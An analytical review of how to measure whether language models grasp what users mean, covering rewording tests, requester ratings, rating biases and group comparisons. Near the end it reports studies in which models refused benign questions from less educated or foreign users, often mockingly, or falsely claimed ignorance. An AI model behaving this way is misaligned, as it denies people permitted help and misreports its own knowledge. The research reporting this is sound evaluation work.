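Changes of intent explained about 20 per cent of the variation for the two small models, Llama 3B and Llama 8B, and about 50 per cent for Llama 70B, Gemma 12B and Gemma 27B. Gemma 12B came close to Llama 70B, which is almost six times as large, so size alone did not determine the result. The average AS across the models was 0.16 in one robustness check and 0.27 in another, so its exact level is uncertain. Answers to social planning questions were more sensitive to wording than answers about health and nutrition, transport or personal finance.

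The method also works for answers that aren't numbers, using entropy (a measure of unpredictability) instead of variance. In a second experiment, the models decided whether a bank should approve a loan. Some rewordings of the instructions shifted Llama 70B's decision on the same applicant.

### Why the small models' higher MVS is not better understanding

The small Llama models had a higher MVS than the larger models, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were better at ignoring wording, because MVS leaves out MU, which made up most of the variation in their answers. Suppose a small model has an IS of 0.20, an AS of 0.05 and an MU of 0.75, and a large one has 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The small model has the higher MVS, 0.80 to 0.71, even though three-quarters of the variation in its answers has nothing to do with the request. Its ICI is lower, at 0.32 compared with 0.59 for the large model.

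A low AS can be just as misleading, because it is a share of the total. If each reply about Terminal B lay 20 minutes from the average for its wording instead of 3, AS would fall from 0.128 to 0.031, even though rewording the question would move the average answer by the same 8 minutes. Llama 3B had an AS of only 0.04 when it estimated how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at different times. But its IS was 0.03, so it gave much the same scattered guesses whichever time the question specified.

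### Consistent misreadings

A model that misreads every wording in the same way gets a high ICI. Suppose a model always takes "operating income" to mean the income of a company's largest segment, and a tester asks it about 12 companies in ten wordings each. Its answers differ between companies but never change with the wording, so its ICI is a perfect 1, even though everyone who wanted the company total got the wrong figure. A model that always gave the walking time to people who asked about the shuttle, and vice versa, would also lose no points.

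Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found a model that was consistent but rarely correct. They reworded factual and mathematical questions and marked each answer to the factual ones as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On one set of obscure factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B received conflicting marks for only 4 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for GPT-4.1. But Llama answered under 1 per cent correctly and declined to answer nearly all the rest, while GPT-4.1 answered 38 per cent correctly.

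Kunievsky and Evans intend their measure to complement accuracy. They suggest also applying it to whether each answer is correct, which would show whether errors depend on wording. But if a model is always wrong, there is no variation in correctness to divide up.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) separates the two problems for probability estimates. Some of these estimates have to fit together arithmetically, so any mismatch is an error. The researchers ask for the estimates in three wordings, then measure how much the mismatch varies with the wording and how much of it persists across all three.

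If testers of understanding had a record of the answer each requester wanted, they could separate the error that persists across wordings from the variation that wording adds. Suppose a shuttle takes 12 minutes, and three wordings of a question about it get average answers of 30, 32 and 34 minutes. The persistent error is about 20 minutes, and wording shifts the answer by only about 2. The model may have interpreted the question as being about walking, or it may have overestimated the shuttle's travel time. Testers would need a further check to tell which, such as having the model restate the question.

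### Different questions with the same answer

Requiring different intents to get different answers is a problem when two different questions have the same correct answer. A model that understands both "How many minutes are there in an hour?" and "How many seconds are there in a minute?" will answer 60 to each. Kunievsky and Evans avoid this problem by defining an intent as the distribution of answers the user wants. In their example, one user asks whether a coin will land heads (1) or tails (0), and another asks whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive (1) or negative (0). Both should get 1 half the time, so the two requests count as one intent.

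This is far from the ordinary meaning of intent. A model that confused the coin with the number would have misunderstood both people, but this would not count as a misunderstanding under the definition. Kunievsky and Evans also write that two prompts share an intent if they reliably get the same distribution of answers from the model. Taken literally, that makes the test circular, because a model could never answer the same intent inconsistently. The experiment avoids this problem by taking its intents from the questions themselves.

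Even so, IS depends on how far apart the true answers are. If the shuttle took 12 minutes and the walk 13, a model that understood perfectly could have an IS close to zero. IS can therefore rank models on the same questions, but scores from different tests are not comparable.

### When the wording carries the intent

The method treats every difference between rewordings as irrelevant, though some matter. The traveller whose flight is boarding wants the same route as the one who asks for the fastest way, but she might also want to hear that staff can take late passengers to the front of the security queue. A model that mentioned this only to her would be responding sensibly, yet its AS would rise.

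Translation can also change a question by accident. In one rewording that Kunievsky and Evans print, "warehouse workers" with back pain have become "warehouse operators", which could mean the people who run the warehouse. Two annotators checked 200 rewordings. One judged that 95 per cent preserved the intent, and the other 91 per cent. At least one annotator objected to 25 rewordings, but both objected to only three, which gives a kappa of 0.16. Kunievsky and Evans attribute the low kappa to the rarity of objections, which is largely right, but the disagreement still leaves it uncertain which rewordings changed the intent. If 5 per cent of rewordings did, and they were spread at random, about 40 per cent of the questions would have at least one among their ten versions.

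Kunievsky and Evans argue that such faults are unlikely to explain the differences between models, since all five received the same rewordings. But a model will change its answer only if it distinguishes "workers" from "operators". Faulty rewordings may therefore penalise models that make such distinctions, which could be part of why the larger models seemed more sensitive to wording.

### Evidence from other paraphrase tests

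Other studies have found the opposite effect of size. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, larger models in the Qwen 3 family were more stable across rewordings than smaller ones. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 open models and also found that greater size reduced sensitivity to wording. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. A model that gets nearly every mathematics problem right can't change many of its answers, whereas its estimates can always shift. Small models' random scatter also lowers their AS, as in the Terminal B example.

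Separating AS from MU requires sending each wording more than once. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a similar division of variance but runs each wording only once, so it can't separate the effect of wording from any randomness in the replies. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the two effects by giving models either five wordings of a question or the same wording five times. In 11 of 12 comparisons, using five wordings made it significantly more likely that at least one answer was right and less likely that all five were, so wording had an effect beyond random variation.

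Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the sensitivity to rigid answer matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Kunievsky and Evans used GPT-4.1-mini to extract a number from each reply. One annotator judged 94 per cent of the extractions correct, and another judged 91 per cent correct. Most extraction errors would add to MU, but they would raise AS if certain wordings led models to reply with a range instead of a single figure.

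Averages can also hide instability. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, rewording usually changed accuracy by no more than five points. Yet for one small Qwen model in one test, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across rewordings on 23 per cent of the questions. Overall accuracy stayed exactly the same because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

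### Whose wordings?

Kunievsky and Evans suggest that AS could help detect unfairness, because wording often varies with dialect and education. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it rewords questions by translating them into Japanese and back. This produces standard, sometimes slightly stilted English, not the English of any particular community.

Asking an LLM for paraphrases has a similar limitation. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that two LLMs given no restrictions mostly rewrote text formally or swapped synonyms, although the classification of these paraphrases was error-prone. The researchers instead requested five specific kinds of paraphrase: changing prepositions, swapping synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, changing formality, and rewriting in African American English.

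The average hid differences between kinds of rewrite. On a test of social bias, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell by only 0.12 per cent on average, but it rose by 1.92 per cent with formal rewrites and fell by 1.6 per cent with synonyms. The quality of the rewrites limits what such figures can show. When Chataigner and colleagues checked their automatic filter against human judgments, they found that the annotators had rejected most of the changes of voice that the filter accepted. None of the three annotators had expertise in AAE, so their approval is weak evidence that an AAE speaker would write the AAE versions.

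Wordings from real people would give a better comparison of groups. A tester could give members of two groups the same intents, ask them to write the requests in their own words, and compute AS for each group. The table shows the average answers four hypothetical models might give to three wordings from each group. Every writer wants to know how long the shuttle takes, and the correct answer is 12 minutes.

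| Model | Answers to group A | Answers to group B | AS within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for both | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 12, 12 | Zero in both |
| Unsteady for B | 12, 12, 12 | 4, 12, 20 | Zero in A, above zero in B |
| Wrong for B | 12, 12, 12 | 32, 32, 32 | Zero in both |
| Wrong for both | 32, 32, 32 | 32, 32, 32 | Zero in both |

Computing AS separately for each group detects only the model whose answers to group B vary with wording. It does not detect the model that consistently gives group B the walking time. That failure is arguably more serious, because someone in group B who rewords her question will get the same wrong answer again.

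Comparing the two groups' average answers would detect that model. Pooling all the wordings would too, because the 20-minute gap between the groups then counts as variation due to wording, but the pool has to be balanced. If a share *p* of the wordings comes from group A, the gap adds *p* × (1 − *p*) × 20² to the variance. It adds 100 when the groups are equal in size, but only 36 when group A supplies 90 per cent of the wordings.

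The tester should also compare the two groups' figures in minutes squared, or divide both by the same total. Dividing each figure by its own group's total would make a group that gets more erratic answers look less affected by wording. Even then, comparing AS assumes that the score measures the same thing in both groups (measurement invariance).

Comparing answers with one another cannot expose the model that is wrong for both groups. When a model is wrong only for group B, the comparison also cannot show which group it misread. To identify either error, the tester needs to know that these people were asking about the shuttle.

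## Can the person who asked score the result?

The traveller who asked about the shuttle knows what she meant, so she can report a misunderstanding if the model tells her how long the walk takes. Comparing answers could not establish this. She is also the only person who can check the reply against what she needed. But she may like or dislike a reply for reasons unrelated to whether the model understood her, so the way a tester collects her verdict matters a great deal.

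### A procedure for the requester

For the CV question, requester scoring could work like this:

1. As in a restatement check, the owner first records what she needs, but she adds what would count as success: "Remove the empty page after my CV, so that it prints on one sheet." The tester stores this record and nobody edits it.
2. She sends the request in her own words and reads the reply.
3. With her record in front of her, she answers three separate questions. Did the reply address what she meant? Was it correct? Was it well expressed? She can answer "can't tell" to any of them.
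4. She tries the advice and reports whether the CV now prints on one sheet.

| Reply | Addressed what she meant? | Correct? | Well expressed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished advice on cutting old jobs | No | Yes | Yes | Blank page still there |
| Clear steps using a menu command that doesn't exist | Yes | Can't tell | Yes | Blank page still there |
| The right fix, buried in the ninth paragraph | Yes | Can't tell | No | Blank page gone |

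She has to try the advice to learn that the menu command doesn't exist and that the buried fix works. For other requests, the outcome might be whether an office accepted a form or whether code ran. The outcome also has to match her record, because code can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate websites for people, with LLMs playing the requesters. For four of the agents, the simulated requesters wrongly judged 42 to 64 per cent of failed actions complete when they saw only the final reply and the open browser tabs. The range fell to 25 to 38 per cent when they also saw the resulting state of the site. Real people may be fooled more or less often.

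Each question should cover only one thing. The questionnaire in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) sensibly separates task success from how the user felt. But its success item asks for a single yes or no on whether the system found what the user was looking for, gave all the necessary information and supplied a booking reference. A "no" could mean that the system misunderstood the user or only that it left out the reference number.

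### Why the record has to come first

A persuasive answer can change what a requester wants, just as a clarifying question can. The CV owner might read in the reply that employers prefer short CVs and decide that she had needed to trim hers all along. If she recorded what she wanted only then, her record would match the reply.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people often construct a preference when asked about it, and that they can explain choices they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many then explained why they had chosen the face they were holding.

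That research did not involve requests to a language model. A tester could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning half the participants to write down what they meant before seeing the reply, and the other half to do so after seeing it. If more replies match the accounts written afterwards, the difference is the reply's influence.

A requester may have good reason to change her mind, since a reply can show her something better than what she first wanted. She can write what she wants now in a second note and leave the first unchanged. Understanding should be scored against the first note.

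The record should also be concrete, because "I value accuracy" would be a poor guide to what someone wanted from a particular reply. Chen and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated the general importance of seven qualities, such as being factual, then scored models' replies to their own prompts. People who called a quality important gave little or no extra credit to replies that scored higher on a text-based measure of it, although they did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Specific requests were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

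### Studies that separate the ratings

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, asked 84 people to rate replies on two five-point scales. One was for relevance to the implied intent of a message, and the other was for overall quality, meaning clarity, coherence and usefulness. The 30 messages implied a question, implied a need for guidance ("My laptop is slow and keeps crashing") or expressed a feeling. For some replies, the model had received a short definition of the kind of message it was answering. This hint raised both ratings:

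| What the message did | Gain in relevance | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Implied a question | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Implied a need for guidance | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Expressed a feeling | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The two ratings don't rise and fall together, which suggests that people can tell relevance from quality to some extent. The evidence is weak, though, because the differences between kinds of message were not significant.

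Hota and Jokinen, rather than the raters, wrote all 30 prompts, so "relevance to the implied intent" means relevance to what a rater thought someone else's message implied. People often disagreed about that. When 51 other people sorted the same messages into the three kinds, their kappa was 0.41, and for one message the most popular choice got only 43 per cent of the votes. None of the messages came from a person with a real need, so nobody could say who was right.

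In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), participants in the United States rated their own conversations with voice assistants. They held 776 ten-minute conversations, each with one of seven assistants, and scored understanding separately from naturalness, response quality and effectiveness on a six-point scale. However, the researchers assigned the scenario for 80 per cent of the conversations. The question about understanding also covered speech recognition and tone of voice, so a low score could mean the assistant had misheard a word.

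In their comments, 82 of the 621 participants who expressed some dissatisfaction (13.2 per cent) complained that the assistant had misunderstood their intent, and 54 complained about speech recognition. An LLM sorted the comments, so these counts are approximate. For Ultravox, the weakest assistant, the share complaining about misunderstood intent was 32.7 per cent.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses tasks closer to real needs. Its 115 participants planned meals, gifts and trips or worked on learning a skill, guided by their own needs and preferences. They marked each reply separately for satisfaction and for hallucination (invented content), and were satisfied with 6,799 of 8,060 replies, or 84 per cent. But someone can be satisfied with a gift idea that ignores half of what she asked for. None of these studies combines a real need, a record of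 that need written beforehand and a separate question about whether the reply addressed it.

### One good feature can colour every rating

A *halo effect* occurs when a person's overall impression, or one striking feature, influences her ratings of everything else. A user who likes a warm, well-organised reply may also rate it as correct and relevant without checking either.

Gan and colleagues' ratings fit this pattern. Across conversations, the score for understanding correlated at 0.68 with response quality and at 0.52 with naturalness, although an assistant can sound robotic and still understand a request. Average scores for understanding and for quality put the seven assistants in the same order, so the separate question added nothing to the ranking. In *SENSE-7* (2025), people rated replies in their own chats on seven aspects of empathy. The ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.961,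 which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.8 between aspects.

High correlations don't prove a halo effect, because a model that understands people better may also give better answers. Similarly, participants in Chen and colleagues' study perceived longer replies as more "factual and informative", but longer replies often do contain more information.

A tester can separate the two explanations by writing plain and polished versions of a reply with the same content and showing each to a different half of the requesters. If requesters rate the polished version higher for addressing what they meant, the difference is a halo effect. Asking about intent first, on a separate page, may also help.

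Researchers can also check ratings against verified outcomes. In some of Gan and colleagues' conversations, participants used the assistant for tasks such as booking a flight, and a panel on the screen showed them which steps it had completed. Qwen3-Omni completed 36.6 per cent of the steps and GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 55.7 per cent, yet participants rated Qwen3-Omni slightly higher for effectiveness, at 3.93 versus 3.80.

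### Misses that nobody reports

The person who asked knows what she meant, but she may not know whether the reply gave her what she asked for. If she asked for Meta's operating income and got the wrong figure, she would probably still mark the request as understood.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested how well people notice a subtle feature of a reply: agreement with the user's own account of what happened and who was to blame. Such agreement could entrench a distressing interpretation. GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts in its default manner, as a friend and as a therapist, and it agreed more often as a friend. They then showed replies to 94 members of the public and asked directly about such agreement. By majority vote, the public raters caught 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. They also rated the friend and therapist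 replies almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

A preference score would therefore have missed a real difference between the replies. The 60 per cent detection rate is imprecise (confidence interval 42 to 75 per cent), and the trained raters agreed only moderately about this feature (kappa 0.40). The public raters also judged replies to other people's posts. A poster might find it even harder to notice that a reply has simply taken her side, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't measure how often people notice that a model has misread their request.

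Unnoticed misreadings can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a model misreads 30 of 100 requests from each of two groups. People in group A notice 24 of the misreadings, and people in group B notice 15. Requesters then report 76 successes in group A and 85 in group B, so the model appears to serve group B better because people in that group noticed fewer misreadings.

Even when users notice that the assistant misunderstood them, they may not report it. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), 10 of 16 users described assistants that drifted from the original goal of a task. Half of the 16 said they would often just rephrase or repeat the request. The inexperienced users often gave up, some because they didn't know they could give feedback. A company that counts complaints will miss these failures, and will miss more of them among users with less experience of such systems.

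### Groups that rate differently

Two people can give different scores to equally good replies. One may think it rude to give a low score, or may have expected so little that a partial answer impresses her. Another may reserve the top score for a perfect answer. If these tendencies are more common in one group than in another, the groups' average ratings will differ even when the model understands both equally well.

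Some groups of users may score more generously than others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that differences in how people use survey scales are largely individual and have little to do with social or demographic traits. But that analysis concerns whether people space their answers evenly. Someone who adds a point to every answer still spaces them evenly, so the finding doesn't rule out this difference between groups.

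Asking people to choose between two replies avoids part of the problem, since a generous rater is generous to both. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used this method in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* with 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, who chose their own topics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups. People aged 55 and over declared a tie in 12.5 per cent of comparisons, against 9.7 per cent for those under 35, so people may still differ in how big a gap they need before they name a winner. Choosing between two replies also doesn't show whether both missed the point.

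### Anchoring vignettes

*Anchoring vignettes* are short descriptions that every respondent rates on the same scale as their own case. Because everyone rates the same descriptions, consistent differences between people's ratings indicate differences in how they use the scale. Researchers use these vignettes in surveys of well-being. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), for example, had respondents rate described lives from 0 to 10 to control for how each person used that scale.

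For language models, the vignettes would be scripted exchanges. Each one states what an imaginary requester needs, then shows her message and the reply. Suppose two groups rate three such exchanges, and their own, from 1 to 10 for how well the reply addressed what the requester meant:

| Exchange | Group A's average | Group B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted: the reply misses the point | 2 | 5 |
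| Scripted: the reply addresses half the need | 5 | 7 |
| Scripted: the reply addresses the whole need | 8 | 9 |
| Their own | 7 | 7 |

Both groups give their own replies a 7, so the model seems to serve them equally well. But group B also gives a 7 to a reply that addresses only half the need. From a complete miss to a complete success, group A's ratings rise by 6 points and group B's by 4, so each of B's points is worth 1.5 of A's. On group A's scale, group B's average for its own exchanges becomes

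2 + 1.5 × (7 − 5) = 5

The raw scores hid a gap of two points. We can check the conversion against the half-successful exchange, where group B's 7 becomes 5, the same score that group A gave. If the 7 had become 3 or 6, a straight-line conversion would have been wrong.

The conversion works only if both groups interpret each script the same way. This is hard to ensure here because the groups may read the imaginary requester's message differently, and the conversion would then treat a difference in interpretation as a difference in scale use. Stating the requester's need outright reduces this risk. Having members of both groups check that the messages sound natural to them also helps.

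Vignettes also work only if people judge the scripts by the standard they apply to their own conversations. Someone who is too polite to criticise an assistant that has just tried to help her may be willing to criticise one in a script, and the vignettes would then understate her generosity. Vignettes also can't correct for misses that the user didn't notice. Someone rating a script knows what the requester needed and can easily see the failure, but the person with the wrong figure for Meta has no such help. Her score of 9 will stay the same after conversion unless someone checks the figure.

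## Why do fluency, politeness and accuracy mislead when groups are compared?

Asking every user to record what she wants and judge the reply takes time, so testers who compare groups of users often score something easier, such as how fluent, polite or accurate the replies are. These proxies can rank models roughly correctly, because a model that understands more requests usually also writes better and gets more facts right. They work less well for comparing groups, because the same model answers everyone and its replies can be equally polished for two groups even if it misreads one of them far more often.

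### How a proxy shrinks or invents a gap

Let *U* be the share of a group's requests that a model understands, and *Q* the average surface quality of its replies, from 0 to 1. The group's average score on a proxy is then roughly

score = *a* + *b* × *U* + *c* × *Q*

Here *b* and *c* are the weights on understanding and surface quality. The offset *a* covers anything else that moves a group's score, such as strict raters. If the weights are the same for both groups, subtracting group B's score from group A's gives

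observed gap = gap in *a* + *b* × gap in *U* + *c* × gap in *Q*

Suppose a model understands 90 per cent of group A's requests and 75 per cent of group B's. Its replies to both groups are equally polished, the offsets are equal, and *b* is 0.2.

observed gap = 0 + 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.75) + 0 = 0.03

The gap has shrunk from 15 points to 3, which also makes it easier to mistake for chance. If scores vary from request to request as much as understanding does, detecting a gap one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many requests.

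The same proxy can still rank models well. In this hypothetical example, *c* is 0.8 and *a* is zero:

| Model | Understanding, A and B | Surface quality, both groups | Proxy score, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 and 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.87 |
| Second | 0.80 and 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.79 |
| Third | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 and 0.58 |

The models are in the right order, but every gap between the groups appears only a fifth as large as it is. The first model also seems to serve group B better than the second serves group A (0.87 against 0.80), although it understands a smaller share of group B's requests than the second does of group A's.

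A proxy can also show a gap where understanding is equal. If a model understands 90 per cent of requests from both groups, but the surface quality of its replies is 0.90 for group A and 0.80 for group B, the observed gap is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. That is more than twice the gap that a real difference in understanding produced. Rater error can also hide a real difference. If generous raters add 0.03 to every group B score, the real difference of 15 points disappears from the scores.

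A tester who knew that *b* was 0.2 could recover the true gap by dividing the observed gap by 0.2, but only if she also knew that the offsets and the surface quality were equal.

### Checking that a score works the same way in both groups

Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of a construct get the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) uses psychometrician William Meredith's stricter definition, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match, not just the average. Without invariance, a score of 0.8 may correspond to different levels of understanding in different groups.

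A weaker form, *metric invariance*, requires equal weights but allows different offsets. It lets us compare changes in the two groups' averages, but not the averages themselves. Suppose an update to a model raises group A's score by 0.01 and group B's by 0.02, with no change in surface quality. Understanding then improved twice as much for group B, because each group's offset is the same before and after the update.

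Testers can look for failures of invariance one question at a time. Psychologists call such a failure *differential item functioning*. The tester first uses an independent check, such as comparing the model's restatement with the requester's record, to sort requests into those that the model understood and those it missed. She then compares the two groups' answers to each question within each set. The table gives hypothetical percentages of people who answer "yes":

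| Question | Understood: group A | Understood: group B | Missed: group A | Missed: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reply address what you meant? | 92 | 91 | 12 | 13 |
| Was it polite? | 95 | 75 | 94 | 74 |
| Was it correct? | 90 | 89 | 84 | 60 |

The question about meaning works the same way in both groups. Differences of a point can easily arise by chance, so testers apply a significance test to each question. For politeness, the groups differ in offset: group B is 20 points less likely than group A to call a reply polite, whether or not the model understood the request. For correctness, they differ in weight. When the model misunderstands the request, the share who call the reply correct falls by 6 points in group A and by 29 in group B.

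*Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a seven-question survey about AI agents that act for people in online dating. Two questions, both about being on the receiving end of such agents, worked differently in the two language versions. People who answered in English had to be more receptive before they moved off the lowest answer, but they were more receptive on average. The two effects nearly cancelled, so adding up the answers would have hidden the difference. Correcting for this left the survey's main findings almost unchanged.

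Deciding which cases to compare is the hard part. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that the standard test requires groups matched on ability, which is hard to define for language models because the language of a test affects how well they do. Matching people on their total score from the same questionnaire doesn't solve the problem. If every question is biased against group B, the total is biased too, and no single question will stand out. The matching therefore needs a separate check that works equally well for both groups.

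### Fluency and politeness

Fluency depends mostly on how a model habitually writes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers checked replies from four models for errors. They marked 6.9 per cent of Falcon 40B's replies as irrelevant but only 1.4 per cent as not fluent, so about four-fifths or more of the irrelevant replies were fluent. Current models make even fewer grammatical mistakes, so fluency is now even less useful for telling whether a reply serves the request.

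When replies to different groups do differ in fluency, the reason may have nothing to do with understanding. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) took real prompts for writing tasks, varied the fluency of the English, and sent them to 34 open models. The replies mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the prompts, but not their spelling mistakes. Someone who writes less fluent English may therefore get a less fluent reply even when the model understood the request perfectly. Some people may welcome this, such as those who want a letter in their own plain style. But the overall quality of the replies also differed substantially between the most and least fluent prompts.

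Communities also disagree about what counts as polite. "You might like to try deleting the page break" may seem courteous to one reader and evasive to another, who would prefer "Delete the page break". If more people in group B prefer directness, a model that hedges everything will get lower politeness ratings from them even when it understands them. Using the same raters for both groups only hides this, because raters from group A would give the hedged replies full marks even though group B found them irritating.

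### Accuracy and the user's biography

Accuracy can mislead too, although a model usually has to identify a question to answer it correctly. As the Meta example showed, a figure can be accurate and still answer a question the user didn't mean. Accuracy can fall even when the question is clear.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, demonstrated this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They put short user biographies in front of multiple-choice questions and left the questions themselves unchanged. One set, SciQ, contains 1,000 questions from science exams. The other, TruthfulQA, contains 817 questions that target common misconceptions. In one comparison, the biographies had similar wording and the same hobbies but differed in education and country. The percentages of correct answers were:

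| Model and test | No biography | US, highly educated | Iran, highly educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
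| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's accuracy on the science questions fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian and by 4 for the less educated American. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, although it lost two or three points on SciQ with a different set of less educated biographies. Llama's results are harder to interpret. Every biography lowered its SciQ score, including the highly educated American's. The less educated Iranian got Llama's worst results on one test and its best on the other, so whether Llama appears to have served this person badly depends on which test is used.

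A separate comparison varied English proficiency. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users who wrote as non-native speakers, and accuracy fell most for those who were also less educated. The models date from early 2024, so the figures don't describe current systems.

These falls in accuracy are not necessarily falls in understanding. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure to answer correctly, and Claude refused 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent without a biography. In one of their examples, the question asked which bombs release an especially large share of their energy as heat. Without a biography, Claude answered "nuclear". When the question came from a less educated Russian villager, it declined to discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. That reply shows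 that Claude had identified the subject of the question, even though it would score nothing for accuracy and might score well for politeness.

When the same villager asked for the name of a type of diagram, Claude gave the right answer, a bar graph, in mock broken English. That reply would get full marks for accuracy, although many people would find it insulting. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of Claude's refusals to less educated users, and in under 1 per cent of its refusals to highly educated ones. Testers who want to measure understanding should at least count refusals separately from wrong answers. The published refusal rates combine several biographies and both tests, so readers can't tell from them how much of Claude's 26-point fall came from refusals.

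### Could the biography change the right answer?

A user's biography can change which answer suits them. A neuroscientist and someone who left school early may want different explanations of how memory works, and advice about employment law depends on where the user lives. If the study had used open questions, different answers for different users might have been a sign of good understanding.

This argument is weak for multiple-choice science questions, because their correct answers are the same in every country. It is a little stronger for TruthfulQA, which includes questions about law, which varies by country. If suitability explained why Claude's accuracy fell for the less educated Iranian, we would expect a larger fall on TruthfulQA than on SciQ, but accuracy fell by 12 points on TruthfulQA and 26 on SciQ.

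Another possibility is that the biography obscures the request. People expect what others tell them to be relevant, so a paragraph about fishing followed by a question about bombs is confusing, and a model might respond as if the user wanted to chat. This could explain why adding any biography lowered Llama's score on SciQ. But the highly educated Iranian and the less educated one had identical hobbies, so it doesn't explain why Claude scored 94.8 per cent for the first and 69.3 per cent for the second.

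Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested the issue more directly with six models. They removed questions whose answers might be subjective and told the models to be objective. They argued that a model may adapt its phrasing to the user but should not change the facts. On biomedical research questions, adding a randomly chosen biography lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3 from 40.2 to 18.1 per cent. The newer models lost less. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 49.4 to 45.1 per cent and DeepSeek-r1 from 45.1 to 41.8. On an older set of trivia questions, neither of these two models lost a full percentage point.

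Education mattered in some of these tests too, though less privileged users didn't always get less accurate answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered 48.5 per cent of difficult science questions correctly for users with a basic reading level and 53.8 per cent for advanced readers. But on a set of obscure factual questions, Claude Sonnet 3 answered more accurately for users with little expertise than for senior experts.

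Akpinar and colleagues also looked at 2,000 cases in which adding a biography changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something, often on a question it had answered correctly without the biography. Other failures look like real misreadings. A user who introduced himself as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the "Vouli". The model refused to help with safecracking, which he hadn't asked about, and never gave the answer, Greece. This misreading and a false claim of ignorance lower an accuracy score by the same amount.

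### From biographies to real users

Results from the biographies in the MIT study may not apply to users whose background shows only in how they write. Few people introduce themselves before asking a question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that the biographies were often caricatures. One describes "Jimmy", from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and whittles wood. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that, in two small open models, stating that the user was Black increased refusals, while writing the instruction in African American English reduced them almost to zero.

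*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of cue to a user's age, gender or ethnicity, including names, outright statements and earlier conversations, across seven models. The choice of cue could change whether a model appeared to treat groups differently, and outright statements produced larger differences than subtler cues. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), models shown earlier conversations by Black users inferred that the user was Black less than 2 per cent of the time. The biography studies are therefore good evidence that accuracy can change while the question stays the same, but poor evidence of the size of the differences between real groups.

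Comparing groups' real conversations avoids the artificial biographies, but people in different groups may ask about different things. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that models' answers to high-stakes questions often differed significantly between groups, though not by much, and that the differences came mainly from the topics of the preceding conversations. If group B asks more tax questions and a model is bad at tax, its accuracy for group B will be lower even if it understands every request. Giving both groups the same intents to express removes the difference due to topic.

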